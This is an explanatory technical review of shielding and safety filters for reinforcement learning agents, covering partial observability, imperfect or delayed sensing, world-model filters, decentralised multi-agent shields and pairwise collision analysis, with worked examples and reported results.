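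## What can a shield guarantee when it cannot observe the state exactly?

A shield can still guarantee safety if it tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. On a physical robot, sensors miss or misread part of the state, and their readings arrive late. When a robot receives only camera images and nobody has listed the states that could produce them, the shield has to rely on a learned model, so the shield's guarantees are statistical at best.

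### Acting safely in every possible state

The standard model of incomplete sensing is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability $O(z \mid s)$ of observing $z$ in state $s$. The agent sees $z$ but not $s$. From its past actions and observations, it can work out a belief, which gives each state a probability. The states with a probability above zero form the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, a support $B$ becomes

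$$B' = \{\, s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields of this type with deep reinforcement learning. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid failure from every support that could follow. As in the safety game, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer includes transitions that never happen, the drone still avoids the failure set, but omitting a possible transition can invalidate the guarantee.

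Suppose a drone in fog is next to a mast but doesn't know whether it is west of the mast (state W) or east of it (state E). The wind is too strong for hovering. The drone would crash if it flew east in W or west in E. Flying north is safe in both states and leads past a sign visible only from the western side. The support is {W, E}, so the shield permits only north. If the drone then sees the sign, one state remains and the shield can permit more actions. If a building blocked the way north, no action would be safe in both states, although the drone could escape from either if it knew which one it was in.

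Carr and colleagues tested their shield on six grid tasks. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after initial training, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
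| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

They conclude that agents initially trained with a shield remain safe after it is removed. This is nearly true when the shield is removed gradually, but agents that lost it suddenly still committed about half as many violations as agents trained without one. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input didn't make it safe either, because the support doesn't include information about where an action could lead.

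In one task, the agent had to escape from a faster robot that it could see only at close range. When the robot could have been in many places, the shield blocked some moves, and the agent scanned the grid instead. The scan ruled out some of these positions, so more moves became safe again.

The main obstacle is the number of possible supports, which is 1,023 for a model with 10 states and more than $10^{30}$ for one with 100. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the model into overlapping parts, computes a shield for each, and permits only the actions that all of these shields allow. In its tests, a single shield was feasible for models of up to 10,368 states, while the split version handled one of 49,235 states in about 77 minutes. For moving obstacles, *Safe POMDP Online Planning among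 Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* checks only whether the agent can stay safe for the next few steps from every state in its current support.

A shield can sometimes make up for a missing measurement by remembering earlier observations. For example, a single position reading doesn't show whether a car near a wall is parked or moving too fast to stop. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proves how many positions a shield must remember to enforce limits on motion when its states contain only positions. The shield needs the latest position to enforce a speed limit on the next move, the latest two to limit acceleration, and in general the latest $k$ to limit the $k$-th derivative of position.

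### Sensors that are sometimes wrong

A support-based shield can become useless if the sensors make mistakes. If the drone's camera occasionally mistakes W for E and E for W, no reading ever rules out either state, so the shield never permits flying east or west. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, accept some risk instead. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves and has labelled examples of what its vision system reports in each state. From these examples, they compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for the error rates. The shield permits an action $a$ if

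$$\sum_{s \,:\, a \text{ is safe in } s} b(s) \;\ge\; \beta$$

for every belief $b$ that is consistent with the intervals and the observations so far.

Suppose the drone starts with even odds on W and E, and $\beta$ is 0.95. In W, the camera reports "W" with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. In E, it wrongly reports "W" with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10. After one report of "W", the lowest probability of W consistent with these ranges is $0.90/(0.90+0.10) = 0.90$, so the shield blocks flying west. After a second report from the same place, the lowest probability is $0.81/(0.81+0.01) \approx 0.988$, so the shield permits flying west. This calculation treats the two errors as independent. If fog causes the same mistake twice, the second report adds much less evidence than calculated here.

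The intervals bound the error rates for each state separately, so they remain valid when a new task policy visits some states more often than the old one did. Conformal methods that calibrate on all states together lose their guarantee then. But if the fog is thicker than in the labelled examples, the error rates can fall outside the intervals. The guarantee also covers each permitted action separately, so the risk can add up over many decisions.

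Tracking every consistent belief exactly is intractable, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose the beliefs in a larger set that a linear program can handle. In experiments on four tasks, including steering an aircraft along a runway centreline by camera, the method worked for the smaller models but not for the largest. A faster version samples some of the possible beliefs, but it loses the guarantee because the sample can leave out the most dangerous one.

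### When readings arrive late

A delayed reading also leaves the shield with a set of possible states. The set contains every state the environment could be in now, given the reading and the actions the agent has taken since.

In the corridor example, the robot needs a gap of 7 metres to hold its speed for another step. If its latest reading is half a second old, it can correct for its own movement, but the person may have come up to 1 metre closer. After this correction, the measured gap has to be at least 8 metres, or at least 10 metres if the reading is 1.5 seconds old.

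*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extends the safety game to delayed observations. With a delay of $\delta$ steps, the agent has to choose each action $\delta$ steps before it sees the state in which the action takes effect, so it can't respond immediately when another agent turns. The shield therefore stores the last $\delta$ actions along with the latest observed state. The algorithm that computes the shield first solves the game without a delay and discards the states from which the agent can't stay safe. It then repeats this for a delay of one step, two steps and so on up to $\delta$, discarding more states as it goes. This works because a state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the delay.

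They tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario, another car could brake or accelerate at will as both cars approached a junction. In the other, pedestrians could move 1 metre in any direction every half-second. The shielded car avoided every collision, and it braked earlier when the delay was longer. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps (1.5 seconds). Because the model rounds positions and speeds, the car occasionally reached a state where the shield had no safe action. No violation followed, but the proof doesn't cover those moments.

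A third test measured the effect of delay. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. With no delay, the robot collected 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps on average, and the shield intervened 91 times. With a three-step delay, the average fell to 26.8 treasures, and the shield intervened 122 times. The designer has to choose the longest delay to plan for, and the guarantee doesn't cover readings that arrive later.

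### Shields for camera images

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, none of which directly gives the position of a person or the friction of a floor. A world model is a set of neural networks that learns a simpler description from recorded images and actions. One network, the encoder, compresses recent images into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers with no predefined meaning. Another predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state for each action. A shield can use these predictions to simulate what might happen next.

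Approximate model-based shielding, introduced in 2023, does this by sampling. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, simulate many futures of $n$ steps and count how many remain safe. If the estimated probability of safety is too low, a fallback policy takes over. They prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth if the number of simulations is at least

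$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 1,060 simulations. The theorem also requires that, in every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true and predicted next-state distributions not exceed $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$. With a horizon of $n = 20$ steps, the model would have to predict a 50% chance to within about a quarter of a percentage point, which nobody can check for every situation a camera might record.

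In three simulated navigation tasks, agents with this shield committed 41% to 63% fewer violations than agents that used the same type of world model with a constraint on expected cost. The shielded agents still committed thousands of violations during training, and they usually earned less reward.

Latent safety filters learn a safety value function on the compressed state instead of simulating futures before each decision. The approach is the same as for other high-dimensional systems, except that a network must also learn what counts as failure, usually from labelled images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) adds a safety rule in ordinary language to the filter's input, so one filter can enforce different rules. The researchers report fewer violations and some transfer to rules absent from training. They also tested whether vision-language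 models can recognise failures such as spilling or toppling an object, which are hard to express as a distance.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots in *CrossSafe*. The filter uses a pretrained vision network and a description of the position and motion of each part of the robot's arms. In simulation, robots whose planner ignored an added obstacle hit it in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced the rate to 39.8% on robots used in training and 49.8% on a robot not used in training. On one such unseen robot, collisions became more common with the filter. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that these rates remain high and that the filter has no formal guarantee.

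### Disturbances inside a world model

A robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula can't see how slippery the spatula is, so the same movement may put the egg on the plate or flip it over. A world model trained on both outcomes predicts a spread of next states, but ordinary latent safety filters average over that spread, so they can rate an action safe even though it sometimes fails.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, plan against the worst plausible prediction instead. Their method, LUCID, replaces the physical disturbance in the Isaacs equation with a change to the model's prediction:

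$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(z),\; \max_a \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the learned safety margin, and $\mathcal{F}(z,a)$ is the set of plausible distributions over the next latent state. A distribution belongs to this set if it is close enough to the model's prediction and rarely produces latent states unlike those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. A network learns to find the most harmful distribution in the set, while the fallback policy learns to withstand it.

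They tested this on a simulated arm that had to slide one block onto another. The block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them. These are the results for one of the task policies:

| Filter | Failures | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54% | 44% |
| average prediction | 54% | 45% |
| worst of several sampled predictions | 50% | 46% |
| LUCID without the check against training data | 43% | 0% |
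| LUCID | 19% | 73% |

Without the check against training data, the disturbance network could generate impossible accidents, such as a block falling from a stable position, and the robot never finished its task. LUCID also helped when the block's properties were fixed, reducing failures to 18% from 39% with the averaging filter. This is probably because small differences in a block's position are hard to see in the images but can determine whether it falls. Seo and Bajcsy report that the failure rate fell from 44% to 13% in experiments with a real robot arm serving fried eggs.

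The worst case in LUCID is weaker than that of reachability analysis. Training only discourages the disturbance network from leaving the plausible set, and the network may not find the most harmful prediction. The conformal guarantee holds on average over situations like those in the calibration data, but the search for harmful predictions leads away from them.

### Hazards that never reach the shield

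Suppose the robot in the corridor navigates by camera, and a closed glass door looks the same as an open passage. If the designer's model includes both possibilities, a support-based shield keeps both in its set of possible states and makes the robot slow down. But if the model leaves out the door, the set never includes it, however accurately the shield tracks everything else.

A shield that uses a world model can distinguish only the states that the model's encoder distinguishes. If the encoder maps the open passage and the closed door to the same latent state, the value function assigns them the same value, so the shield must allow an action in both cases or block it in both. This can happen even when the door is faintly visible. World models often learn by reconstructing images, and a thin door frame covers so few pixels that omitting it barely affects the training score.

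Calibration doesn't reveal when the encoder leaves out the glass door, because Seo and Bajcsy compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. The door is missing from both, so the measured error can be small right up to the collision. They acknowledge that their method can't recover outcomes the world model has not learned to represent, and call for training data with more failures and rare events. Such data could teach the encoder to detect a faint door frame. If the glass leaves no trace in the image, the robot needs another sensor, such as ultrasound.

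## How can several learning agents be shielded without a central controller?

Designers can give each agent its own shield and choose the shields jointly, so that no combination of permitted actions is unsafe. Such a set of shields is called a decentralised shield. Each shield in the set restricts only its own agent, so the agents don't have to consult each other before they act. The methods described so far protect one agent from others that its designer does not control. A decentralised shield can permit more actions because it also limits what the other agents do, but its guarantee holds only if every agent runs its shield.

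### One shield for everyone

The most direct way to protect a team is to use a central shield, which checks the agents' joint action (the combination of all their actions at one step). ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues compute such a shield from a safety game that treats the whole team as a single player (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2021). The shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalises only the agents whose actions it changes. If one robot stays in its cell and another tries to move there, the shield stops only the second robot.

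The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost 10 million. On four grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents. A central shield also has to receive every agent's proposed action and respond before any agent moves, which requires fast, reliable communication.

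Their second method, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. To cross a border, an agent needs permission to leave one block and enter the next. If the new block's shield rejects the move, the agent stays where it is, so the old block's shield has to keep the agent's cell free until the agent has left. On two navigation tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented every collision in 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the agents collided about 207 times on one task and 14,419 times on the other.

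Waiting at borders can delay the agents. On three of the four grid maps, they earned almost as much reward as with a central shield, but on the fourth their average reward fell from 74 to 38. The designers also had to draw the blocks by hand. Agents within a block still depend on a common shield, which can handle only a fixed number of them.

### Two robots at a doorway

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small example to show what a team can lose without a common shield. Each of two agents chooses 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots on opposite sides of a doorway with room for one, where 0 means "wait" and 1 means "enter". The team earns the most reward from (1,0), in which robot 1 enters and robot 2 waits.

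| Shields | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one central shield | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| separate shields, no assumptions about the other robot | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| separate shields, robot 2 must wait | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |

If each robot's shield has to guard against anything the other robot might do, neither robot may go through the door. If the designer requires robot 2 to wait, robot 1 can go through safely, which makes the best joint action possible again.

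Separate shields cannot allow exactly the three joint actions that the central shield allows. If both robots are free to choose 0 or 1, they can also produce (1,1). The joint actions that separate shields allow always form a rectangle, in which every action open to robot 1 can occur with every action open to robot 2. The designer has to find a rectangle that contains only safe joint actions, and methods differ in what each agent may assume about the others.

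### Independent permissions

In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that splits a central shield into individual ones. For each state, it works as follows:

1. Choose any safe joint action and permit each agent its part of it.
2. Pick another action of one agent and combine it with everything the other agents may already do.
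3. Permit the action if all of these combinations are safe. Then try the next one.

At the doorway, the algorithm might start with (0,0). Permitting robot 1 to enter adds only (1,0), which is safe. Permitting robot 2 to enter as well would add (0,1) and (1,1), so the algorithm does not allow it, and robot 1 has the right of way. If the algorithm had checked robot 2 first, robot 2 would have the right of way and the team would have lost its best joint action. The algorithm makes this choice before learning starts, without using reward.

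A shield with memory of past events needs a further check, because each agent must update its own copy without knowing what the others did. Suppose several agents each control a valve, and water sometimes fails to flow even through an open one. An agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether another agent's valve is open. If the central shield's next state depends on whether that valve is open, the algorithm excludes any permission that would leave the agents unsure of that state.

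Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields enforce the same safety rule as the central shield. In their grid worlds, the central shield allowed two agents an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the individual shields allowed 22.07. Agents with either kind of shield earned similar rewards in most tests, with no collisions.

However, the algorithm starts from a central shield, so it still requires exponential computation. All agents must also observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions, and the model used to build the central shield must be accurate. Melcer and colleagues report that several early versions of their models contained "subtle but serious bugs".

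### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute the individual shields directly. Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random. The nine cars behind it are learning agents, and each observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

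In a line of cars, only the last can have a shield at first. Any other follower could be hit from behind, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore establish the guarantees from back to front. The last car's shield can guarantee a safe gap without relying on any other car. The shield of the car ahead of it can assume that guarantee, and so on up the line. Each shield needs only three variables, however many cars there are.

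After 12 hours, the researchers had completed less than 3% of the computation for a central shield with two followers. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, computing the central shield took 78 minutes and computing the decentralised one took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, they computed one individual shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine followers. The method also worked for ten connected chemical production units, some of which can avoid running empty only if their suppliers also avoid running empty.

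The order matters because circular reasoning can fail. Suppose each robot at the doorway guarantees no collision, assuming the other does too. Then each robot's shield can let it enter, so both may enter and collide. With a fixed order, each guarantee relies only on guarantees the designer has already established.

Some teams have no suitable order. If two robots carry a pane of glass too heavy for one, each can hold up its end only as long as the other does, so neither can give the first guarantee. The designer also has to write the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

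### Contracts that the designer certifies together

Adalat and colleagues allow guarantees to depend on each other by checking them all at once. Their contract gives each agent one obligation, such as "robot 2 always waits". They write obligations in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. A program then certifies the contract in five steps:

1. It checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
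2. For each obligation, it builds a monitor that detects when the agent has broken it beyond repair. It combines the monitors with the model of the environment.
3. It starts with all combined states and deletes those in which an agent has already broken an obligation.
4. It deletes every state that has no safe rectangle of actions. A rectangle is safe if every joint action in it leads only to states that are still on the list.
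5. It repeats step 4 until nothing changes. If the starting state is still on the list, the contract passes, and each agent's shield permits the actions on its side of the rectangle.

This is a safety game in which the team may choose only rectangles. The contract for the pane of glass passes, because if both robots may only hold on, the glass stays up and the same choice is safe at the next step. The circular argument at the doorway fails, because a rectangle in which both robots may enter includes (1,1). The team stays safe because it starts in a state on the final list, and every permitted joint action leads to another state on the list.

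A contract can be safe but earn little reward, so the program certifies a whole library of them. For the doorway, one contract could oblige robot 2 to wait and another could oblige robot 1 to wait. During training, a selection program tries each contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes. After that, it usually picks the contract $C$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1,N\})}{N_C}}.$$

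Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the team's average reward under the contract, $N_C$ is the number of blocks that used it, and $N$ is the total number of blocks. All three give less weight to older blocks, because the agents keep improving. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The team changes contracts only between episodes and uses only certified ones, so the search for reward cannot make the team unsafe.

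Adalat and colleagues tested 15 variants of learning algorithms, with and without shields, in six simulated environments. The table shows how many contracts the program considered and how many it certified.

| Environment | Safety rule | Considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
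| Flatland (trains) | no deadlocks | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-based foraging | no failed attempts to pick up food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure plate | keep a way back through the doors | 2 | 1 |
| Warehouse robots | do not block the delivery queue | 1,369 | 16 |

Contracts made the most difference where the robots depended on each other. In the pressure-plate environment, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. Until it arrives, the runner must always have a way back. Without assumptions about the other two robots, a shield has to stop the runner from going through the doors. The certified contract requires them to stay on their plates, so the runner can go through. In the Connector and warehouse environments, no set of shields without such assumptions could enforce the safety rule. Where ordinary decentralised shields existed, agents with contracts earned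 more reward, approaching that of a centrally controlled team.

These teams had only two or three learning agents, and each setting had three training runs. The combined model in step 2 covers the whole team, so it still grows exponentially with the number of agents. The method needs no central controller during operation, but it still needs a central computation beforehand. It also requires that each agent can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy is available if some contract in the library permits it, but not that the selection program finds that contract.

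### Every possible outcome counts

All three kinds of decentralised shield give a deterministic guarantee, even when the environment is random. Like the safety game for a single drone, they guard against every outcome that has a positive probability.

Suppose robot 2's brakes fail once in a million times, so that it rolls into the doorway when it should wait. The joint action (1,0) can then end in a collision, so the shields must block it, as they do (1,1). The team can still use (0,1). If robot 1's brakes can fail too, even (0,0) can end in a collision, and no contract passes. A deterministic guarantee can therefore be impossible even when the team's risk of collision is tiny. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic obligations to future work.

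### Shields that merge when agents meet

Factored shields can delay agents that travel together. When two robots cross a border in single file, the shield for the area they are leaving has no information about whether the first robot will get through, so it makes the second one wait. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next $k$ steps. When agents come close together, the method merges their shields into one that checks their joint actions. It splits the shield when they move apart, and computes a new one when an agent is about to leave the covered states or the old shield expires.

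On grid maps with four agents, these dynamic shields prevented all collisions, and the agents reached their targets in fewer steps than with factored shields. In a continuous simulation with known dynamics and up to 12 agents, the shielded agents again had no collisions in the tests. On one task, 12 agents trained with the same learning algorithm and a collision penalty instead of a shield had about 38 collisions. When the shields used a learned model of the dynamics, the safety rate fell below 100% but stayed above 90%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors in the learned model.

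Brorholt and colleagues also point out that looking $k$ steps ahead does not guarantee safety after those steps. A robot driving towards a wall, for instance, may already be too close to stop when the collision first comes within those $k$ steps. Agents in a merged shield also have to share information, and if the whole team gathers in one place, their shields merge into a central one, which requires exponential computation.

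### Learning the shields from violations

In 2025, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method that needs neither a model nor a written safety rule. The agents only find out, after each joint action, whether it was a violation. Each agent $i$ has a network that gives its own actions a score $F_i$ between 0 and 1, and its shield permits actions that score above 0.5. During training, the program combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action:

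$$F(s,a) = \max\Big\{ D(s,a),\; \min_i F_i(s,a_i) \Big\}.$$

It trains $F$ towards 1 for safe joint actions and almost 0 for violations. If $F$ is close to 0, the lowest individual score must be too, so at least one agent's shield blocks its part of the violation. The extra network $D$ accounts for safe joint actions that separate shields have to give up. At the doorway, the program can block (1,1) by giving robot 2's "enter" a score of 0. The minimum for (0,1) is then also 0, although (0,1) is safe. $D$ corrects the prediction, but the action stays blocked. The program also scales each agent's scores so that the agent's best action always gets 1, which leaves every agent at least one permitted action.

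The tests used a grid world and a simulated kitchen where two cooks must not collide. Unsafe actions per episode fell to zero by the end of training. In the kitchen, the shielded agents received almost as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents that were only penalized for collisions learned nothing useful. But the shields learn what is unsafe from violations, so they cannot prevent the early ones. Even after training, they prevent unsafe actions only where the networks predict correctly. The method also requires that agents observe the full state and that every state has a safe joint action. The second requirement excludes robots that can become too fast to stop in time.

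### Making unsafe actions less likely

A probabilistic logic shield lowers the probability of a risky action instead of blocking it. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend such shields from one learner to several. The designer writes rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities, and the rules give each action a probability of being safe. The shield then turns the agent's policy $\pi$ into

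$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a robot's policy enters the doorway with probability 0.8, and its shield rates entering as 50% safe and waiting as 100% safe. The shield lowers the probability of entering to $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$. The overall probability of a safe action rises from 60% to 67%, which still leaves a high risk at a doorway. The shield rules out only actions it rates 0% safe.

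Chatterji and Acar prove that every agent's shielded policy is, on average, at least as safe as its original policy, as measured by the agent's own shield. This result does not guarantee that any particular step is safe, or limit the chance of a collision if the shields misjudge the other agents.

### When one agent is a stranger

The deterministic guarantees assume that every agent runs the shield designed for it. The proof by Adalat and colleagues, for instance, covers only episodes in which every agent takes actions that its own shield permits. If another company's robot replaces robot 2 at the doorway, it might not wait. Robot 1's shield still lets robot 1 enter, so the two can collide.

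A designer can treat the stranger as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the front car of their platoon. The shields then guard against every move the model allows the stranger to make. How much the other agents lose depends on where the stranger is. At the doorway, robot 1 must stay out whenever the stranger might enter. If a human driver joins the middle of a platoon, the car behind can treat the human's car like the front car, as long as the driver stays within the model's limits. The car ahead loses its guarantee against being hit from behind. A crash there can spread forward, because the damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car in front of it.

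Chatterji and Acar report that shielding only some agents can still make the group considerably safer, because shielded agents can influence unshielded ones. However, they count any behaviour that follows the designer's rules as "safe", including cooperation in economic games, so their result is weak evidence that partial shielding prevents collisions.

Certified shields may not protect agents from each other if the agents follow different contracts. Suppose robot 1 follows the contract in which robot 2 waits, while robot 2 follows the one in which robot 1 waits. Each robot's shield then lets it enter, and the two can collide even though both contracts passed every check. In the method by Adalat and colleagues, agents therefore have to agree on a contract before an episode begins. This requires some communication during training, but none once the team has settled on a contract and each agent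 can work out its own permitted actions.

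## Why can agents that are safe in pairs collide in a group?

Agents that are safe in pairs can collide in a group because each agent can take only one action at a time, and the action that avoids one neighbour may lead into another. A shield that checks each pair separately can therefore approve a state from which a collision is already unavoidable. Analysing the whole group would reveal such states, but it takes far too much computation for more than a few agents.

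### Caught between two neighbours

Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor has a neighbour 3 metres away on each side. Both neighbours drive towards it at 2 m/s, which is also the robot's top speed, and the robot can change speed instantly. If only the left neighbour were there, the robot could drive right at 2 m/s and keep the gap at 3 metres forever. If only the right neighbour were there, it could do the same by driving left. Analysing each pair separately therefore gives a safety value of 3 metres.

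With both neighbours present, the two gaps add up to 6 metres, and the total shrinks by 4 metres per second however the robot moves, so one of the gaps must reach zero within 1.5 seconds. Standing still delays the collision as long as possible, while driving right at full speed causes one after 0.75 seconds.

In general, let $J_1(u)$ and $J_2(u)$ be the smallest margins to the two neighbours if the agent follows the plan $u$. A pairwise analysis finds the best plan for each neighbour, but the agent has to use the same plan for both:

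$$\max_u \min\{J_1(u),\,J_2(u)\} \;\le\; \min\Big\{\max_u J_1(u),\; \max_u J_2(u)\Big\}.$$

The left side is the margin the agent can keep from both neighbours, and the right side is the margin the pairwise analyses suggest. For the robot in the corridor, the left side is zero and the right side is 3 metres. Reachability researchers use the name "leaky corner" for the states that are in every pairwise safe set but outside the group's true safe set.

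Separate analyses can work for other kinds of failure. Two aircraft collide only if they are too close both horizontally and vertically, so preventing either one is enough. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows that separate analyses suffice in such cases, even if the parts of the system affect each other. The robot in the corridor, however, has to prevent both collisions with a single choice of speed. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that decomposition techniques that work for many single-agent systems do not generally extend to multi-agent systems.

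If the neighbours in the corridor cooperated, they could stop, but some vehicles can't stop. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that had to fly at 30 m/s or more and could turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second. At their normal speed of 57 m/s, their tightest turn had a radius of 570 metres. Every pair started inside its cooperative safe set, and all three aircraft tried to avoid each other, but they still came closer together than the required separation.

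Three aircraft are too many for a grid-based analysis. Eight aircraft would need 29 variables, and a grid with only 10 points per variable would have $10^{29}$ points. Choi and colleagues say that finding leaky corners without repeating the full analysis is an open problem.

Some methods extend the guarantee by coordinating the vehicles. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) resolves conflicts among three vehicles by deciding which vehicle avoids which. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) divides a larger fleet into teams, so that a method designed for a few vehicles can protect any number of them. These rules protect the fleet only if every vehicle follows them.

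### When no action satisfies every constraint

Control barrier functions run into the same problem. Let $g_L$ and $g_R$ be the gaps to the left and right neighbours, and let $u$ be the robot's speed to the right. If each gap may shrink by at most its own length per second, the robot must satisfy

$$u \ge 2 - g_L \qquad \text{and} \qquad u \le g_R - 2.$$

When both gaps are 3 metres, the robot can choose any speed between −1 and 1 m/s. If it stands still for half a second, both gaps fall to 2 metres and only $u = 0$ is allowed. After that, no speed satisfies both constraints, although the robot could still satisfy either one alone.

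*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) points out that most work on barrier functions for several agents uses pairwise constraints, which can leave no permitted action once the agents' physical limits are included. Researchers still use pairwise constraints because a single barrier function for a whole fleet is hard to find, as *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) explains for uncrewed boats. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) lists earlier work on when several constraints can all be satisfied at once, but much of that work covers special cases, such as linear systems.

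A common remedy is to let the filter violate the constraints at a penalty. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) suggests this as a way to choose the action with the smallest violation. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, do the same for robots with limited acceleration. The filter then always returns an action, but it may not be a safe one. In the corridor, standing still gives the smallest violation, and the robot collides anyway.

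Another option is to brake as hard as possible whenever the constraints conflict. In simulations by Zhang, So and colleagues, this rule kept almost all agents from colliding, but many never reached their goals. Agents that stop for each other can end up in gridlock.

### Training agents to avoid conflicts

Choi and colleagues train agents to avoid being close to several others at once, and use a pairwise filter for the encounters that remain. Their analysis uses the smallest distance that an agent can guarantee to keep from a neighbour, which is $V$ if both cooperate and $V_{\text{worst}}$ if the neighbour tries to cause a collision. If $r_{\text{safety}}$ is the required separation, agent $i$ faces no conflict when two conditions hold:

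1. $V \ge r_{\text{safety}}$ for every neighbour.
2. $V_{\text{worst}} < r_{\text{safety}}$ for at most one neighbour.

Agent $i$ can then cooperate with that one neighbour, while each of the others is far enough away to avoid agent $i$ whatever agent $i$ does. The others may still get in each other's way, so the result does not cover the whole group.

Checking both values for every pair can take a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues reduce the second condition to a distance, the potential conflict range, which is meant to be the smallest distance beyond which $V_{\text{worst}}$ is always at least $r_{\text{safety}}$. They give a range of 1 metre for small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, and 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart. The drone range is too short for some of the speeds they allow. If two drones fly straight at each other at 1 m/s each and react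 when they are 1 metre apart, their maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is too low to keep them 0.5 metres apart. But the range is used only in training, so this error does not affect the filter.

The learned policy uses a graph neural network, which can process any number of neighbours. When more than one neighbour is within the conflict range $r_c$, the agent pays the penalty

$$\sum_{j} \max\{0,\; r_c - d_{ij}\} \cdot \max\{0,\; -p_{ij} \cdot v_{ij}\},$$

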